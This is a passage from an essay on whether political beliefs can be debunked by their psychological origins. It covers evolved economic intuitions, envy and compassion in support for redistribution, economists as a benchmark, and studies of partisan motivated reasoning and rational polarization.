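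The opinions in these examples are now common on the right. In 2025 a Republican president raised American tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s. Other folk beliefs are more common on the left. People evolved to trade with partners they knew, so large, anonymous companies seem dangerous. Boyer and Petersen note that liberals express more distrust of markets than conservatives do, but they suspect that people of all political persuasions are equally likely to hold misguided economic beliefs. Hayek's lecture describes a tribal morality that imposes few obligations toward foreigners, so his argument counts against economic nationalism as well as socialism.

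A single instinct can support opposing political views. Experiments show that young children already think working on an object gives a person a claim to own it. Boyer and Petersen suggest this intuition makes it natural to think that factory owners exploit their workers. But it could just as easily make taxes seem like theft, since people feel they own what they have earned.

Petersen's research on welfare gives the theory its best experimental support. In one series of studies, participants read about various individuals and later had to remember who was who. They confused lazy welfare recipients with people who cheat in everyday life, and unlucky recipients with people who return favours, but they didn't confuse lazy recipients with people who return favours. The results were similar in Denmark and the United States, and among people of different ideologies. In another study, the usual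 difference between Scandinavians and Americans in support for welfare disappeared after they read two sentences describing a particular recipient as lazy or unlucky.

So the left and the right may share an instinct to help the unlucky and refuse the lazy, but disagree about which description fits most recipients. That disagreement is largely factual, and either side could be wrong. The instinct is partly sensitive to the truth, since people's answers change with what they learn about a recipient. But it is insensitive to scale, because people respond to two sentences about one person, which are almost no evidence about a programme that serves millions.

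*Sense or non sense* objects that a theory based on universal features of the mind has trouble explaining differences between individuals and cultures. Anyone who uses the theory against one party has the same problem, because if everybody has these instincts, they can't by themselves explain why only some people favour redistribution. The debunker also needs to show that the other side has overcome its instincts, or has other instincts that happen to lead to the right answer.

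Some writers draw the opposite lesson from the same evolutionary history. Boyer contrasts Paul Rubin, who thinks our evolved taste for exchange favours free markets, with Peter Singer, who thinks our evolved capacity for sharing favours generous welfare. Searles defends Hayek against writers who connect the welfare state's appeal with the sympathy and solidarity of the band, and argues that they must answer the charge of atavism. That demand is fair, because an instinct's age is no reason to follow it, but it applies to Rubin as much as to Singer.

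### Envy, compassion and desert

The accusation that supporters of higher taxes are just envious is easier to test. *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest* (Sznycer, Lopez Seale and colleagues, 2017) reports 13 studies with 6,024 participants in the United States, Britain, India and Israel. The studies measured how compassionate and how envious people were, and whether they expected to gain from higher taxes on the wealthy.

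All three motives predicted support for redistribution, but envy was the weakest predictor. An increase of one standard deviation in compassion went with an increase of 0.28 to 0.39 standard deviations in support, compared with 0.18 to 0.30 for expected gain and 0.10 to 0.14 for envy. Together the three motives explained between 13% and 28% of the variation in support. In the American sample, Democrats were more compassionate than Republicans and expected to gain more, but they were no more envious.

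Sznycer and colleagues also asked people to choose between two tax increases. In the American version, the richest 1% would pay either an extra 10% of their income, which would bring the poor $200 million a year, or an extra 50%, which would bring the poor only $100 million because the rich would have less income to tax. Between 14% and 18% of participants in three countries chose the second, which leaves both the rich and the poor worse off. Envious people were more likely to choose it, but supporters of redistribution were not reliably more likely to. Spite therefore influences some people's views on taxes, but the results don't support attributing that spite to the left in particular.

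A taste for fairness predicted support for redistribution poorly or not at all. This seems to confirm Hayek's view that talk of social justice is a cover for something else, though much depends on how Sznycer and colleagues measured fairness. In one task, participants divided money between themselves and two other people. A division of $120, $100 and $80 counted as fair because the amounts were close together, while one of $165, $100 and $100 counted as compassionate. Someone who thinks justice requires making the worst-off person as well off as possible would choose the second, and Sznycer and colleagues would count this as compassion instead of fairness. They accept that other notions of fairness may well matter.

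Later studies have further weakened the case that envy explains support for redistribution. *Who supports redistribution* (Lin and Bates 2020), a British replication, found that compassion and self-interest predicted support but general envy did not. Malicious envy, which includes wishing that better-off people would lose their advantages, had a small effect in two further samples.

Neerdaels, Blatz and Crusius (2026), in *Politics of Envy*, think that even this effect may be about what people deserve, because people feel malicious envy mostly towards those whose advantages seem unearned. In two American surveys, with 400 and 793 participants, the belief that hard work leads to success correlated with support for redistribution at −0.51 and −0.45. Malicious envy correlated with that support at only 0.08 and 0.07, and did not predict it once they accounted for beliefs about hard work. A German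 survey showed the same pattern, although the correlation between beliefs about effort and support for redistribution was only −0.18.

These are correlations, and people may adopt beliefs about hard work to suit the policies they already favour. So Neerdaels and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 794 Americans imagined living in a village with a wealthy neighbour, Alex. Half read that Alex had become rich through hard work. Their average support for taking Alex's money to help the poor was 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.31 among the others. The difference was about the same for liberals and conservatives. Envy of Alex still predicted support, but less strongly than the belief that the wealth was undeserved.

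Hayek agreed with the left that the rich do not necessarily deserve their wealth. He held that market incomes, which many conservatives defend as a reward for hard work, depend partly on chance and are not based on merit. He thought markets could not work otherwise. Someone who supports redistribution because many fortunes are undeserved is not making the mistake Hayek describes, unless they also overlook what redistribution would cost.

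### Economists as a benchmark

To show that a belief is mistaken as well as instinctive, a debunker needs what Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls "a benchmark for accurate beliefs". Economists have long studied the effects of trade and price controls, and they belong to both parties. But no profession has studied which moral foundations are true in a way that both political camps accept.

Caplan (2001), in *What Makes People Think like Economists*, used a 1996 telephone survey that asked 1,510 Americans and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions. Many of the questions were about possible reasons why the economy was not doing better. The table gives the average answers, where 0 means "not a reason", 1 means "a minor reason" and 2 means "a major reason". The last column shows which side now usually makes each complaint.

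| Suggested reason | Public | Economists | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 | Right |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 | Both |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 | Left |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 | Right |
| Top executives are paid too much | 1.60 | 0.67 | Left |
| Too many people are on welfare | 1.60 | 0.72 | Right |
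| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.78 | Right |

The public took each of these complaints more seriously than the economists did. The gap was about as large for immigrants as for profits, and largest for foreign aid. These answers would reflect badly on either party, though people who favour markets often cite the survey against the left.

The direction of the errors matters too. In *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters* (2007), Caplan argues against the idea that voters' mistakes cancel out. If 90 out of 100 voters toss a coin between two policies and the other 10 know which is better, the better policy will win by about 55 votes to 45. But if a shared bias leads 60 of the 90 to choose the worse policy, that policy wins by 60 to 40.

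Economists might like free trade because they have secure, well-paid jobs. Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, tested this with a regression that estimated how far an economist's answers would differ from those of a non-economist with the same income and job security. If self-interest explained the whole disagreement, this difference would be close to zero, but it was not. Allowing for ideology and party loyalty slightly widened the gap. Right-wing politics couldn't easily have explained it anyway, because 38% of the economists were Democrats and only 20% were Republicans.

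Joshi thinks the public might really be anti-reliable about economics, since instincts formed in small groups could explain its mistakes. But he notes that the public's answers vary a good deal, so they cluster less than partisans' opinions do. He also thinks conservatives' economic views are often closer to economists' than liberals' are, and cites evidence that people who majored in economics are more likely to vote Republican. Caplan found no general advantage for conservatives. Ideology strongly affected people's answers, but it moved them away from the economists' view almost as often as towards it. More education brought people closer to the economists' view, even after he controlled for income.

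The benchmark is imperfect because economists could share a mistake that they learned from the same textbooks and that has nothing to do with their income or party. Some of the survey's questions were also ambiguous. One asked whether a rise in petrol prices was due more to oil companies seeking profits or to supply and demand, although companies can seek profits by responding to supply and demand. 27% of the public gave an answer that counted as supply and demand, compared with 89% of economists, and part of that gap may reflect anger at oil companies.

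Economists have also changed their minds since 1996. In the survey, the public leaned towards the view that trade agreements had destroyed American jobs, and economists leaned towards the view that they had created them. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later showed that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated many manufacturing jobs in some American towns, which had still not recovered a decade later. Most economists continued to think that trade made the country richer overall, but they had underestimated how long the losses would last. Tribal instinct therefore does not fully explain why people worried about their own town's factory.

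In 2013 Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales still found a gap when they compared a panel of leading economists with a sample of the American public. Agreement with policy statements differed by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest where economists agreed most with each other. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that ordinary people doubt assumptions that economists leave unstated. For example, a carbon tax looks less attractive to someone who expects the government to waste the revenue.

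### Rent control, from instinct to error

Rent control shows how the argument is supposed to work. Boyer and Petersen suggest that a landlord who raises the rent without improving the flat looks like a cheat, someone who takes a benefit without giving anything in return. A legal limit on rents seems to correct this. In a hunting band, how people shared the meat usually had little effect on how much they caught, so on this account instinct leads people to treat the amount of housing as fixed. They therefore expect rent control to keep rents down and change nothing else. Boyer and Petersen say that nobody has tested this account directly.

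People do seem to misjudge how the supply of housing affects its price. Clayton Nall, Christopher Elmendorf and Stan Oklobdzija asked Americans in cities and suburbs what would happen if the number of homes in their region rose by 10%, and only 30% to 40% expected prices and rents to fall. But respondents mostly gave the right answers about supply in other markets. That counts against the idea that people instinctively ignore supply, and suggests that they have a more specific belief about housing.

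Rent control in San Francisco shows how large this error can be. In 1994 the city's voters extended it to small apartment buildings dating from before 1980, but not to newer ones. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian compared the two groups of buildings. Landlords who came under the new rule reduced the supply of rental housing by 15%, mainly by redeveloping their buildings or selling to people who wanted to live in them. A voter who had expected these landlords to keep renting out as many homes was wrong by that amount. The researchers estimated that the reduction raised rents across the city by about 5%. Tenants in the controlled buildings were more likely to stay in their homes, so voters who expected the law to protect existing tenants were right.

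People on the right can make a similar error about tariffs. If they instinctively see foreigners' sales as their own country's loss, they may believe that taxing imports will make the country better off. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on imported washing machines. Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot found that washing machine prices rose by about 12% and that the tariffs created about 1,800 jobs, at a cost to consumers of roughly $815,000 a year for each job. Supporters were right that the tariffs would create jobs, but anyone who thought foreigners would pay the tariffs was mistaken.

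In both cases the measurement discredits the belief, and the instinct only helps to explain why so many people share it. We also can't use the instinct to predict which beliefs are wrong. Someone who always says that a policy won't reduce supply will be wrong about many price controls but right about most laws on other subjects.

### Effects and fairness

A supporter of rent control can accept the San Francisco figures and still want the policy, because they care more about an elderly tenant who has lived somewhere for forty years than about a newcomer who pays 5% more. Economists have no special authority on whose interests matter more, and they agree far more about the effects of policies than about what governments should do. The owner of a washing machine factory and its customers may agree on what a tariff costs but disagree about whether the jobs are worth it.

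Egalitarians can also reply that their views rest on arguments. A common one starts from the observation that money matters more to people who have less of it. Suppose that a dollar does ten times as much good for someone who earns $20,000 a year as for someone who earns $200,000. Then taking a dollar from the richer person does more good than harm as long as the poorer one receives more than ten cents of it. This argument takes account of the losses that Hayek thought the sharing instinct ignores. An egalitarian may have found it attractive because of that instinct, but Hayek's story about hunting bands doesn't show which step is wrong.

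Hayek's own standard is not far from the egalitarian's. He suggested that a rule for paying people is just if it does as much as possible to improve the chances of any member of society picked at random. Someone who didn't know which member they would be could reasonably accept a lower total income for society in return for protection against poverty. How much lower depends partly on how far taxes discourage work and investment, which economists can try to measure, and partly on how much weight to give the people who do worst.

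## Group loyalty and biased reasoning on both sides

The economist Anthony Downs pointed out in 1957 that voters gain almost nothing by studying policy, such as what tariffs did to the price of washing machines, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election. That explains why many voters know little about policy, but not why they hold strong opinions about it anyway, or why those opinions so often match their friends'. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi proposes that liberals and conservatives alike hold such opinions because people gain by believing what their group expects.

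### When agreement pays

A creedal belief is a moral, political or religious belief that helps to hold a community together. Joshi argues that such beliefs are likely to follow social rewards instead of the evidence when three conditions hold:

- Being wrong costs the individual almost nothing.
- The group pays close attention to what its members believe.
- The evidence is so complicated that nobody can easily check the answer.

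Joshi's example is Susan, who thinks human-caused climate change is nonsense. A bad climate policy could do enormous harm, but Susan's opinion has almost no effect on whether her country adopts one. Suppose such a policy would cost her $10,000 over her lifetime, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it is adopted. Her mistake then costs her a tenth of a cent on average, whereas she might lose friends or a job if she changed her mind.

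Susan could keep her friends by pretending to agree with them, but people are good at spotting insincerity and pretending is tiring, so it is easier for her to actually agree. Nobody can adopt a belief at will, and even a billion dollars wouldn't get most people to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Joshi proposes that the social rewards of agreeing influence Susan without her noticing, by affecting which articles she reads, what she remembers and how hard she looks for flaws. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth.

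Motivated reasoning works best when both answers have reasons in their favour. A friend who thinks that Theresa May was Britain's prime minister in 2000 will give up that belief after a quick internet search, but one who favours the worse of two economic policies can keep mentioning the jobs that would be lost under the better one.

Suppose Susan's cousin Mark accepts climate change, as all his friends do, and they would think less of him if he didn't. His belief is true, but if he would have believed whatever his friends believed, his opinion is no better as evidence than Susan's. His opinion is better evidence if he trusts climate scientists because of their record. Joshi accepts that most of our scientific knowledge comes from trusting the right people.

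Loyalty can also lead liberals to false beliefs. Many American liberals think that strict voter ID laws keep many minority voters from voting. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons compared turnout across the United States from 2008 to 2018 and found that these laws had not reduced it for any racial group. A liberal activist who repeats this finding risks sounding like a Republican, and being wrong about it does the activist almost no harm. Liberals can still object that the laws burden voters unfairly.

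The three conditions limit which beliefs the argument applies to. It doesn't apply to the belief that humans built the pyramids, even though someone who said aliens built them would get some odd looks and few of us could prove them wrong. Joshi points out that nobody's group loyalty depends on the pyramids, and that the scholars who study them face no pressure to reach a particular answer. The same belief can also be creedal in one place and not in another. Being an atheist may bring severe penalties in a devout village but brings few for a young professional in New York or Paris.

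Joshi thinks that beliefs formed in this way were never justified, and that reading about the psychology only helps people see this. How unreliable the beliefs are depends on where the group got them. If the group adopted them to suit its allies, its members' agreement is no evidence for them. A contrarian who rejects everything the group says escapes this argument, though the contrarian's opinions may be just as bad.

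### How far the doubt should go

The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Robin McKenna argue that motivated reasoning supports a wider scepticism about politically charged beliefs. One possible reason is that motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. If you can't tell which of your political beliefs it produced, you have some reason to doubt all of them, including the ones you formed properly.

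How much doubt this justifies depends on how common motivated reasoning is. Suppose your motivated beliefs are right half the time and your other beliefs are right 90% of the time. If 30% of your political beliefs are motivated and you can't tell which, you should expect 78% of them to be right (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9). If 80% are motivated, the figure falls to 58%. You would have to become less confident in both cases, but your opinions would be close to worthless only in the second.

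This argument gives neither camp an advantage unless one camp reasons this way more than the other. If conservatives did it much more often, a liberal could accept everything Joshi says about loyalty and still claim that the argument mainly discredits conservatives, and vice versa.

### Comparing the two sides

The psychologist John Jost has long argued that conservatives have a stronger need for order and certainty, which should make them more resistant to unwelcome information. The Cultural Cognition Project (2013), a research group led by Dan Kahan, replied that students also judge events in favour of their own university. Universities aren't liberal or conservative groups, so it would be odd if the same tendency were stronger on one side in politics. Clark, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tribalism is Human Nature*, add an evolutionary reason to expect both sides to be equally biased.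 Groups with loyal members tended to defeat groups without them, and the ancestors of today's liberals and conservatives faced the same competition.

Experiments on this question usually show people two versions of the same information. In a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, 48 people with strong views on the death penalty read descriptions of invented research on whether it deters murder. The methods were the same in both versions, but the results differed. Both supporters and opponents thought the research was better when they liked its results.

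In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018), Ditto, Liu and colleagues combined 51 American experiments of this kind, with 18,815 participants. For each experiment they calculated a correlation that measures how much more favourably people judged information that suited their side. The table also gives the average correlations as probabilities, assuming that judgments follow a normal distribution.

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
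|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.235 | 0.255 |
| Chance that someone shown the version that suits their side judges it more favourably than someone shown the other version | 63% | 65% |

Ditto and colleagues compared the two sides' bias within each experiment and found an average difference of 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.038). The bias was modest but common, and was statistically significant in 39 of the 51 samples.

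An average near zero can hide large differences on particular subjects. In a study of affirmative action and same-sex marriage, liberals showed a strong bias (0.54), while conservatives leaned slightly towards the other side's material (−0.20). In a study of health care with 1,633 participants, the figures were 0.11 for liberals and 0.45 for conservatives. In five studies that classified people by their position on the issue instead of by party or ideology, conservatives averaged 0.42 and liberals 0.17. That result might favour Jost, although it comes from only a few studies and the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance.

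Clark and colleagues expect such differences because they think people are most biased about whatever matters most to their group. They suggest that conservatives are more biased about climate change and about whether people choose their sexual orientation, and that liberals are more biased about disadvantaged groups. In one experiment, liberals were more willing to sacrifice a white man than a black man to save others, while race made no difference to conservatives' answers.

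A debunker could therefore still argue that one side is unreliable on a single subject. The argument would not extend to every contested question, because evidence that one side reasons badly about climate change doesn't show that it reasons badly about policing.

### Whether the experiments measure bias

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, object that researchers had chosen the issues and materials for other purposes, and that these choices tended to avoid differences between the two sides. They also deny that the experiments measure irrationality. They argue that discussing bias makes no sense without a standard of accuracy, and that people may reasonably use what they already believe to judge new information.

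Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, reply that the experiments covered many of the most disputed subjects in American politics, including abortion, guns, welfare and immigration. Most of the researchers weren't trying to compare liberals with conservatives, and many hadn't reported separate results for them. Ditto et al. see this as an advantage, since researchers with no stake in the comparison had less reason to skew it.

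The objection about rationality is harder to answer. Suppose you are 90% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder. Half of all studies on the subject are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half are right only 50% of the time. You can't tell which kind a study is by reading it. A new study finds that the death penalty does deter murder.

| The study finds that the death penalty | Probability that the study is sound | Your new probability that it deters murder |
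|---|---|---|
| Deters murder | 26% | 21% |
| Doesn't deter murder | 62% | 5% |

A perfectly rational person would rate the same study much lower when its result is unwelcome. Quillette's *The Bias that Divides Us* (2019) says that scientists do this too, and are right to, because they also have to judge how reliable their sources are. So partisans' preference for studies with welcome results doesn't by itself prove that they are irrational.

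But the unwelcome study should still raise your confidence from 10% to 21%. It would be a mistake to lower the study's chance of being sound to 26% and then use that figure to weigh its result, because you would count your original opinion twice and rise only to about 15%. Ditto et al. make a related distinction between updating a belief and judging the quality of the evidence for it. Someone who judged quality only by agreement with their existing opinions could never learn that they were wrong.

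Some of the experiments are harder to explain as rational. In one, people were more willing to count an unclear ballot mark as a vote when it favored their own candidate. A reasonable expectation that your candidate will win more votes has little bearing on whether a particular mark is clear enough. Ditto et al. also described typical results to 401 Americans. Of those who read about people rating a study's methods by its conclusion, 98% called it bias, though popular opinion can't settle what rationality requires.

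### Arithmetic and logic

Studies can avoid part of this dispute by using problems that have a correct answer. Kahan and colleagues asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of numbers. In one version, the table showed whether crime had fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

| | Crime fell | Crime rose | Share of cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
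| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban, though at first glance the ban seems to work because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the labels reversed, so that the numbers favored the ban, or saw the same numbers presented as results for a skin cream.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they tended to do well only when the right answer suited their politics. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when it did than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for people who were worse with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, making the effort only when the obvious answer is unwelcome. If so, education might make partisans more biased.

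Later studies cast doubt on that conclusion. When Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, people still favoured answers that suited their politics, but numerical ability didn't strengthen the tendency in the way the theory predicts. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between it and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample.

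Kahan's experiment also illustrates the danger of comparing the camps on one issue. Conservatives in it showed a clear bias by Ditto and colleagues' measure (0.35), while liberals showed very little (0.07). Guay and Johnston (2022), in *Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, therefore tested the difference directly in two national survey experiments, on topics including abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. One experiment used a table like Kahan's. In the other, respondents judged whether a study had enough participants and whether it supported a causal claim.

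*Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning* found little evidence that conservatives were more biased. Conservatives did report a greater need for certainty, but that need didn't make people more biased, and Jost's argument depends on it doing so. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*. They checked whether a difference in mathematical ability might be hiding a difference in bias, but Democrats and Republicans scored almost the same on a maths test (42% and 43% by their scoring). The other results also held up.

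Tests of logical reasoning show a similar pattern. Anup Gampa and colleagues asked people whether the conclusions of short political arguments followed from their premises. An argument like "All good laws reduce crime; this law reduces crime; so this is a good law" is invalid, because a bad law might reduce crime too. Liberals were better at spotting such flaws in arguments for conservative conclusions, and conservatives were better at spotting them in arguments for liberal conclusions.

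In a recent study in *Cognition*, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann found that people's prior beliefs about a claim influenced their ratings of everyday arguments for it more than the quality of the arguments did. This gives less reason to hope that better arguments will settle contested questions, but it doesn't show that people were protecting their group, since people also misjudge the logic of arguments with conclusions that no party has an interest in, such as "Mice are insects".

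### Rigidity and intelligence

Even if a camp favours its own side no more than its opponents do, it could still reason worse in other ways. Thomas Costello and colleagues combined 329 samples, totalling 187,612 people, to test whether conservatives are more rigid, for example more dogmatic or less able to adapt their thinking. Social conservatism was consistently associated with rigidity. Economic conservatism had small, inconsistent associations with it, and these weren't statistically significant outside the United States. Some earlier studies had exaggerated the link because their measures of rigidity included political content, the same problem as with the statement about chastity in Haidt's questionnaire.

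Cognitive ability also correlates differently with social and economic conservatism. A 2015 meta-analysis by Emma Onraet and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes, measured largely by scales of authoritarianism and social conservatism. Alexander Jedinger and Axel Burger later found an average correlation of 0.07 between cognitive ability and conservative views on economics. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, someone of above-average ability has about a 44% chance of being in the more socially conservative half of the population and a 52% chance of being in the more economically conservative half.

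Someone who took intelligence as a guide to the truth would therefore lean slightly towards social liberalism and free markets, a combination that neither American party offers. Even that would be hasty, because intelligent people are more likely to go to university, where they may adopt the views of those around them. They may also be better at finding reasons for opinions they already hold. And the differences in intelligence are too small to explain why one camp would be wrong on most contested questions, since each has millions of able members.

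### Why equal bias can produce unequal error

Even if the two camps are equally biased, a partisan can argue that the bias does more damage on the other side. Suppose liberals and conservatives disagree about what share of welfare claims is fraudulent. If each camp fairly assessed what it had heard, liberals would estimate 5% and conservatives 9%. Bias moves each camp's estimate three percentage points in its preferred direction, to 2% and 12%. The table gives each camp's error in percentage points.

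| True share of fraudulent claims | Liberals' error without bias | Liberals' error with bias | Conservatives' error without bias | Conservatives' error with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The biases are equal, but the side that started further from the truth ends up much further away. In the first row, bias adds one point to the liberals' error and three to the conservatives'. In the second row, the positions are reversed.

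Equal bias can lead one side into more error than the other when the evidence is uneven, as real evidence often is. The experiments don't show this effect because the researchers invent equally good evidence for both sides. Suppose that seven out of ten equally good studies find that a policy works, and that everyone gives a study they dislike a third of the weight of one they like. Supporters of the policy will count the evidence as 7 to 1 in its favour, and opponents will count it as 3 to 2⅓ against. Supporters will be right but overconfident, while opponents will be wrong because of the same bias. *Susceptibility of Conservatives to Political Misperceptions* raises the similar possibility that the falsehoods which attract most attention mostly favour conservatives, so that equally biased people would end up with unequal numbers of false beliefs.

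Ditto et al. accept that liberals' and conservatives' beliefs may differ in accuracy, but they don't think measuring the difference would reveal much about psychology, since it could come from biased reasoning, biased sources or both. Accuracy is what matters, though, to someone deciding whom to believe. The experiments can't show which row of the table describes the real world, and a partisan who assumes that their own side started nearer the truth is assuming the point in dispute.

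### How rational people could polarise

Some philosophers think that much of what looks like group loyalty is a reasonable response to different evidence. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst describes growing apart from an old friend, Dan, after Dorst went to a university in a liberal city and Dan became a bartender in a rural town. At first, neither had a firm view on whether guns make people safer, but both could have guessed what they would come to think. In a 2018 poll, 89% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that guns make people safer.

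This is puzzling on the standard theory of rational belief, which says that your present confidence in a claim should equal the average confidence you expect to have after seeing more evidence. If *P* is your probability now and *P*′ your rational probability later, then

*P*(*q*) = E[*P*′(*q*)],

where E stands for the average over everything you might learn. If you expect good evidence to make you more confident, you should be more confident already. So if Dorst and Dan could predict how their opinions would change, it seems that at least one of them must have been about to become irrational.

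Dorst answers that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know what to conclude from it. For example, you might be shown a few letters with gaps between them and asked whether any English word fits. If you find a word, you can be certain that one does, but if you don't, there may be no word or you may have missed it.

Suppose you try 100 such puzzles, half of which have a solution, and you find half of the solutions, so you become certain about 25 puzzles. On the standard theory, your confidence that each of the remaining 75 has a solution should fall to a third, since 25 of them do, and your average confidence across all 100 stays at 50%. But Dorst thinks that if you don't know how many solutions you tend to miss, you can reasonably stay close to 50% on the remaining 75. If you fall only to 45% on those, your average confidence rises to about 59%. You could have predicted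 this rise before you started, even though you could expect each puzzle to make you more accurate.

The same thing may happen with political arguments. People spot flaws more easily in arguments against their opinions, so looking for flaws is more likely to give them clear evidence for their own side. Dorst and Dan could both have reasoned well at every step and still ended up with very different views.

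Daniel Singer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a computer model of people who share reasons but can remember only a limited number. When their memories are full, they forget the weakest reason against the view their reasons support overall. Groups of these people tend to split into opposed camps. Singer and colleagues argue that this is a rational way to use a limited memory, since the forgotten reasons are weak and don't fit with the rest of what the person knows.

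These accounts defend partisans against the charge of irrationality, but not against every debunking argument. If moving to Dan's town would have made Dorst confident that guns make people safer, and moving to the city would have made Dan doubt it, their opinions are better evidence of where they live than of whether guns make people safer. Both could be rational and still be poor guides to gun policy. Their rationality would answer Joshi's charge that their beliefs were never justified, but it would give a listener no more reason to rely on those beliefs.

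### Trusting people on one's own side

*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) gives an accuracy-based explanation of why people believe members of their own party. To decide whether to trust someone, you need to know whether they are competent and might want to mislead you. Somebody who shares your values has less reason to mislead you and may also be a better guide to what you should support. If you think the government should make medicine affordable for everyone, an expert who shares that aim is more likely to recommend a policy that serves it.

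This works only if people choose a party because of their values. Matthew Levendusky studied Americans whose party and position on an issue had stopped matching and later matched again. They had changed their position to fit the party in 53% of cases and changed party in only 28%. If people also get their values from the party, then agreeing with its experts about values is not evidence that the experts are right.

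People also trust members of their party on matters unrelated to politics. Joseph Marks and colleagues found that participants preferred to consult people who shared their political views about classifying invented shapes, even when those people were worse at it. On the accuracy-based account, participants may have expected people with different values to be less honest in a trivial task. That is possible, but one could explain almost any misplaced trust in the same way, which makes the account very hard to test.

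### Partisans as press secretaries

Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, grants that most of the famous experiments can't separate what people want to believe from what they already believe, but argues that partisan motivation best explains the evidence as a whole. Williams proposes that people who identify with a party want to help it win, and so come to think like its press secretary. A good press secretary rarely invents facts, but chooses and interprets them to make the party look good.

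Experiments that assign people a side at random support part of this theory. Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a real accident claim, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver. After reading the same documents, those playing the motorcyclist predicted a much larger award from the judge than those playing the driver, though everyone had an incentive to predict accurately. People who learned their role only after reading the documents disagreed much less. Because roles were assigned at random, differences in upbringing or in which newspapers people trusted can't explain the gap, so having a side to argue for must have affected how they read the case.

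The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that separates political motives from prior beliefs. Participants estimated figures such as the change in a crime rate under a president, choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged whether the message came from a truthful source or a lying one. By their own estimates, either message was equally likely to be true, but they were more inclined to trust a message that suited their party.

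The press secretary theory also explains why partisans believe unpleasant things. Partisans tend to exaggerate the dangers that their party promises to deal with. If they believed whatever made them feel good, supporters of a party that promises to fight crime would think there was little crime. Sports fans and citizens of rival countries also interpret events in their own side's favour, which would be a strange coincidence if partisans were only following the evidence available to them.

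The theory does less well at explaining why people avoid hearing from the other side. A press secretary needs to know opponents' arguments to answer them, but liberals and conservatives are about equally averse to hearing them. Williams accepts that this is a problem, and suggests that people might be showing loyalty, or might get their opponents' arguments from sources on their own side that have already rebutted them.

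Partisans do change their minds when they see strong evidence, and some researchers take this as evidence against the idea that motives drive their beliefs. Williams replies that a press secretary who denied obvious facts would soon lose all credibility. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction, and they came to roughly agree on how many American soldiers had died. But they disagreed about whether that number was high and why nobody had found the weapons. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that Iraq had moved or destroyed them. Knowing someone's party would give you good reason to doubt their explanation for why no weapons were found, but little reason to doubt their estimate of the deaths.

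## Distrust of experts and the choice of sources

Few Americans could check for themselves whether Iraq had hidden weapons. They had to rely on politicians, inspectors, newspapers and radio hosts, as people do for nearly everything they believe about policy. *What should educators do about bad beliefs?* (Levy 2026) describes a voter who supports a party because it promises to cut immigration, which the voter blames for a housing crisis. The voter has learned from other people that the party made this promise, that cutting immigration would help, and that there is a housing crisis. A camp that relied on bad sources could therefore be wrong about many otherwise unrelated subjects.

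### Doing the opposite of what scientists say

The clearest case is Charles, the security guard in Piovarchy's example who believes the opposite of whatever scientists say. If the scientists are right about 90% of yes/no questions, Charles will be wrong about 90% of them, whether he hears them discussing vaccines, volcanoes or fertiliser. Joshi challenges partisans to find this kind of mechanism, in which a single habit determines someone's answers on unrelated subjects.

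Ignoring the scientists would have a much milder effect. The table compares people who follow the scientists, people who ignore them and guess, and people who believe the opposite of what they say.

| What people do with the scientists' answers | How often they are right | How often two such people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow them | 90% | 100% |
| Ignore them and guess | 50% | 50% |
| Reverse them | 10% | 100% |

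People who ignore the scientists are unreliable, and their answers vary widely. Those who believe the opposite of what the scientists say are anti-reliable. They all give the same answers, so they would form a second cluster opposite the first.

Real people probably do some of each. Let *s* be the share of questions that the scientists get right, *f* the share on which a person follows them, and *v* the share on which the person reverses them. If the person guesses the rest, the share they get right is

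1/2 + (*f* − *v*)(*s* − 1/2).

As long as the scientists are reliable, a person will get fewer than half the questions right only if they believe the opposite of what the scientists say more often than they follow them. If the scientists are right 90% of the time, someone who follows them on 50 questions, believes the opposite on 20 and guesses on 30 will get about 62 right. But when this person disagrees with someone who always follows the scientists, they will be right only 10% of the time.

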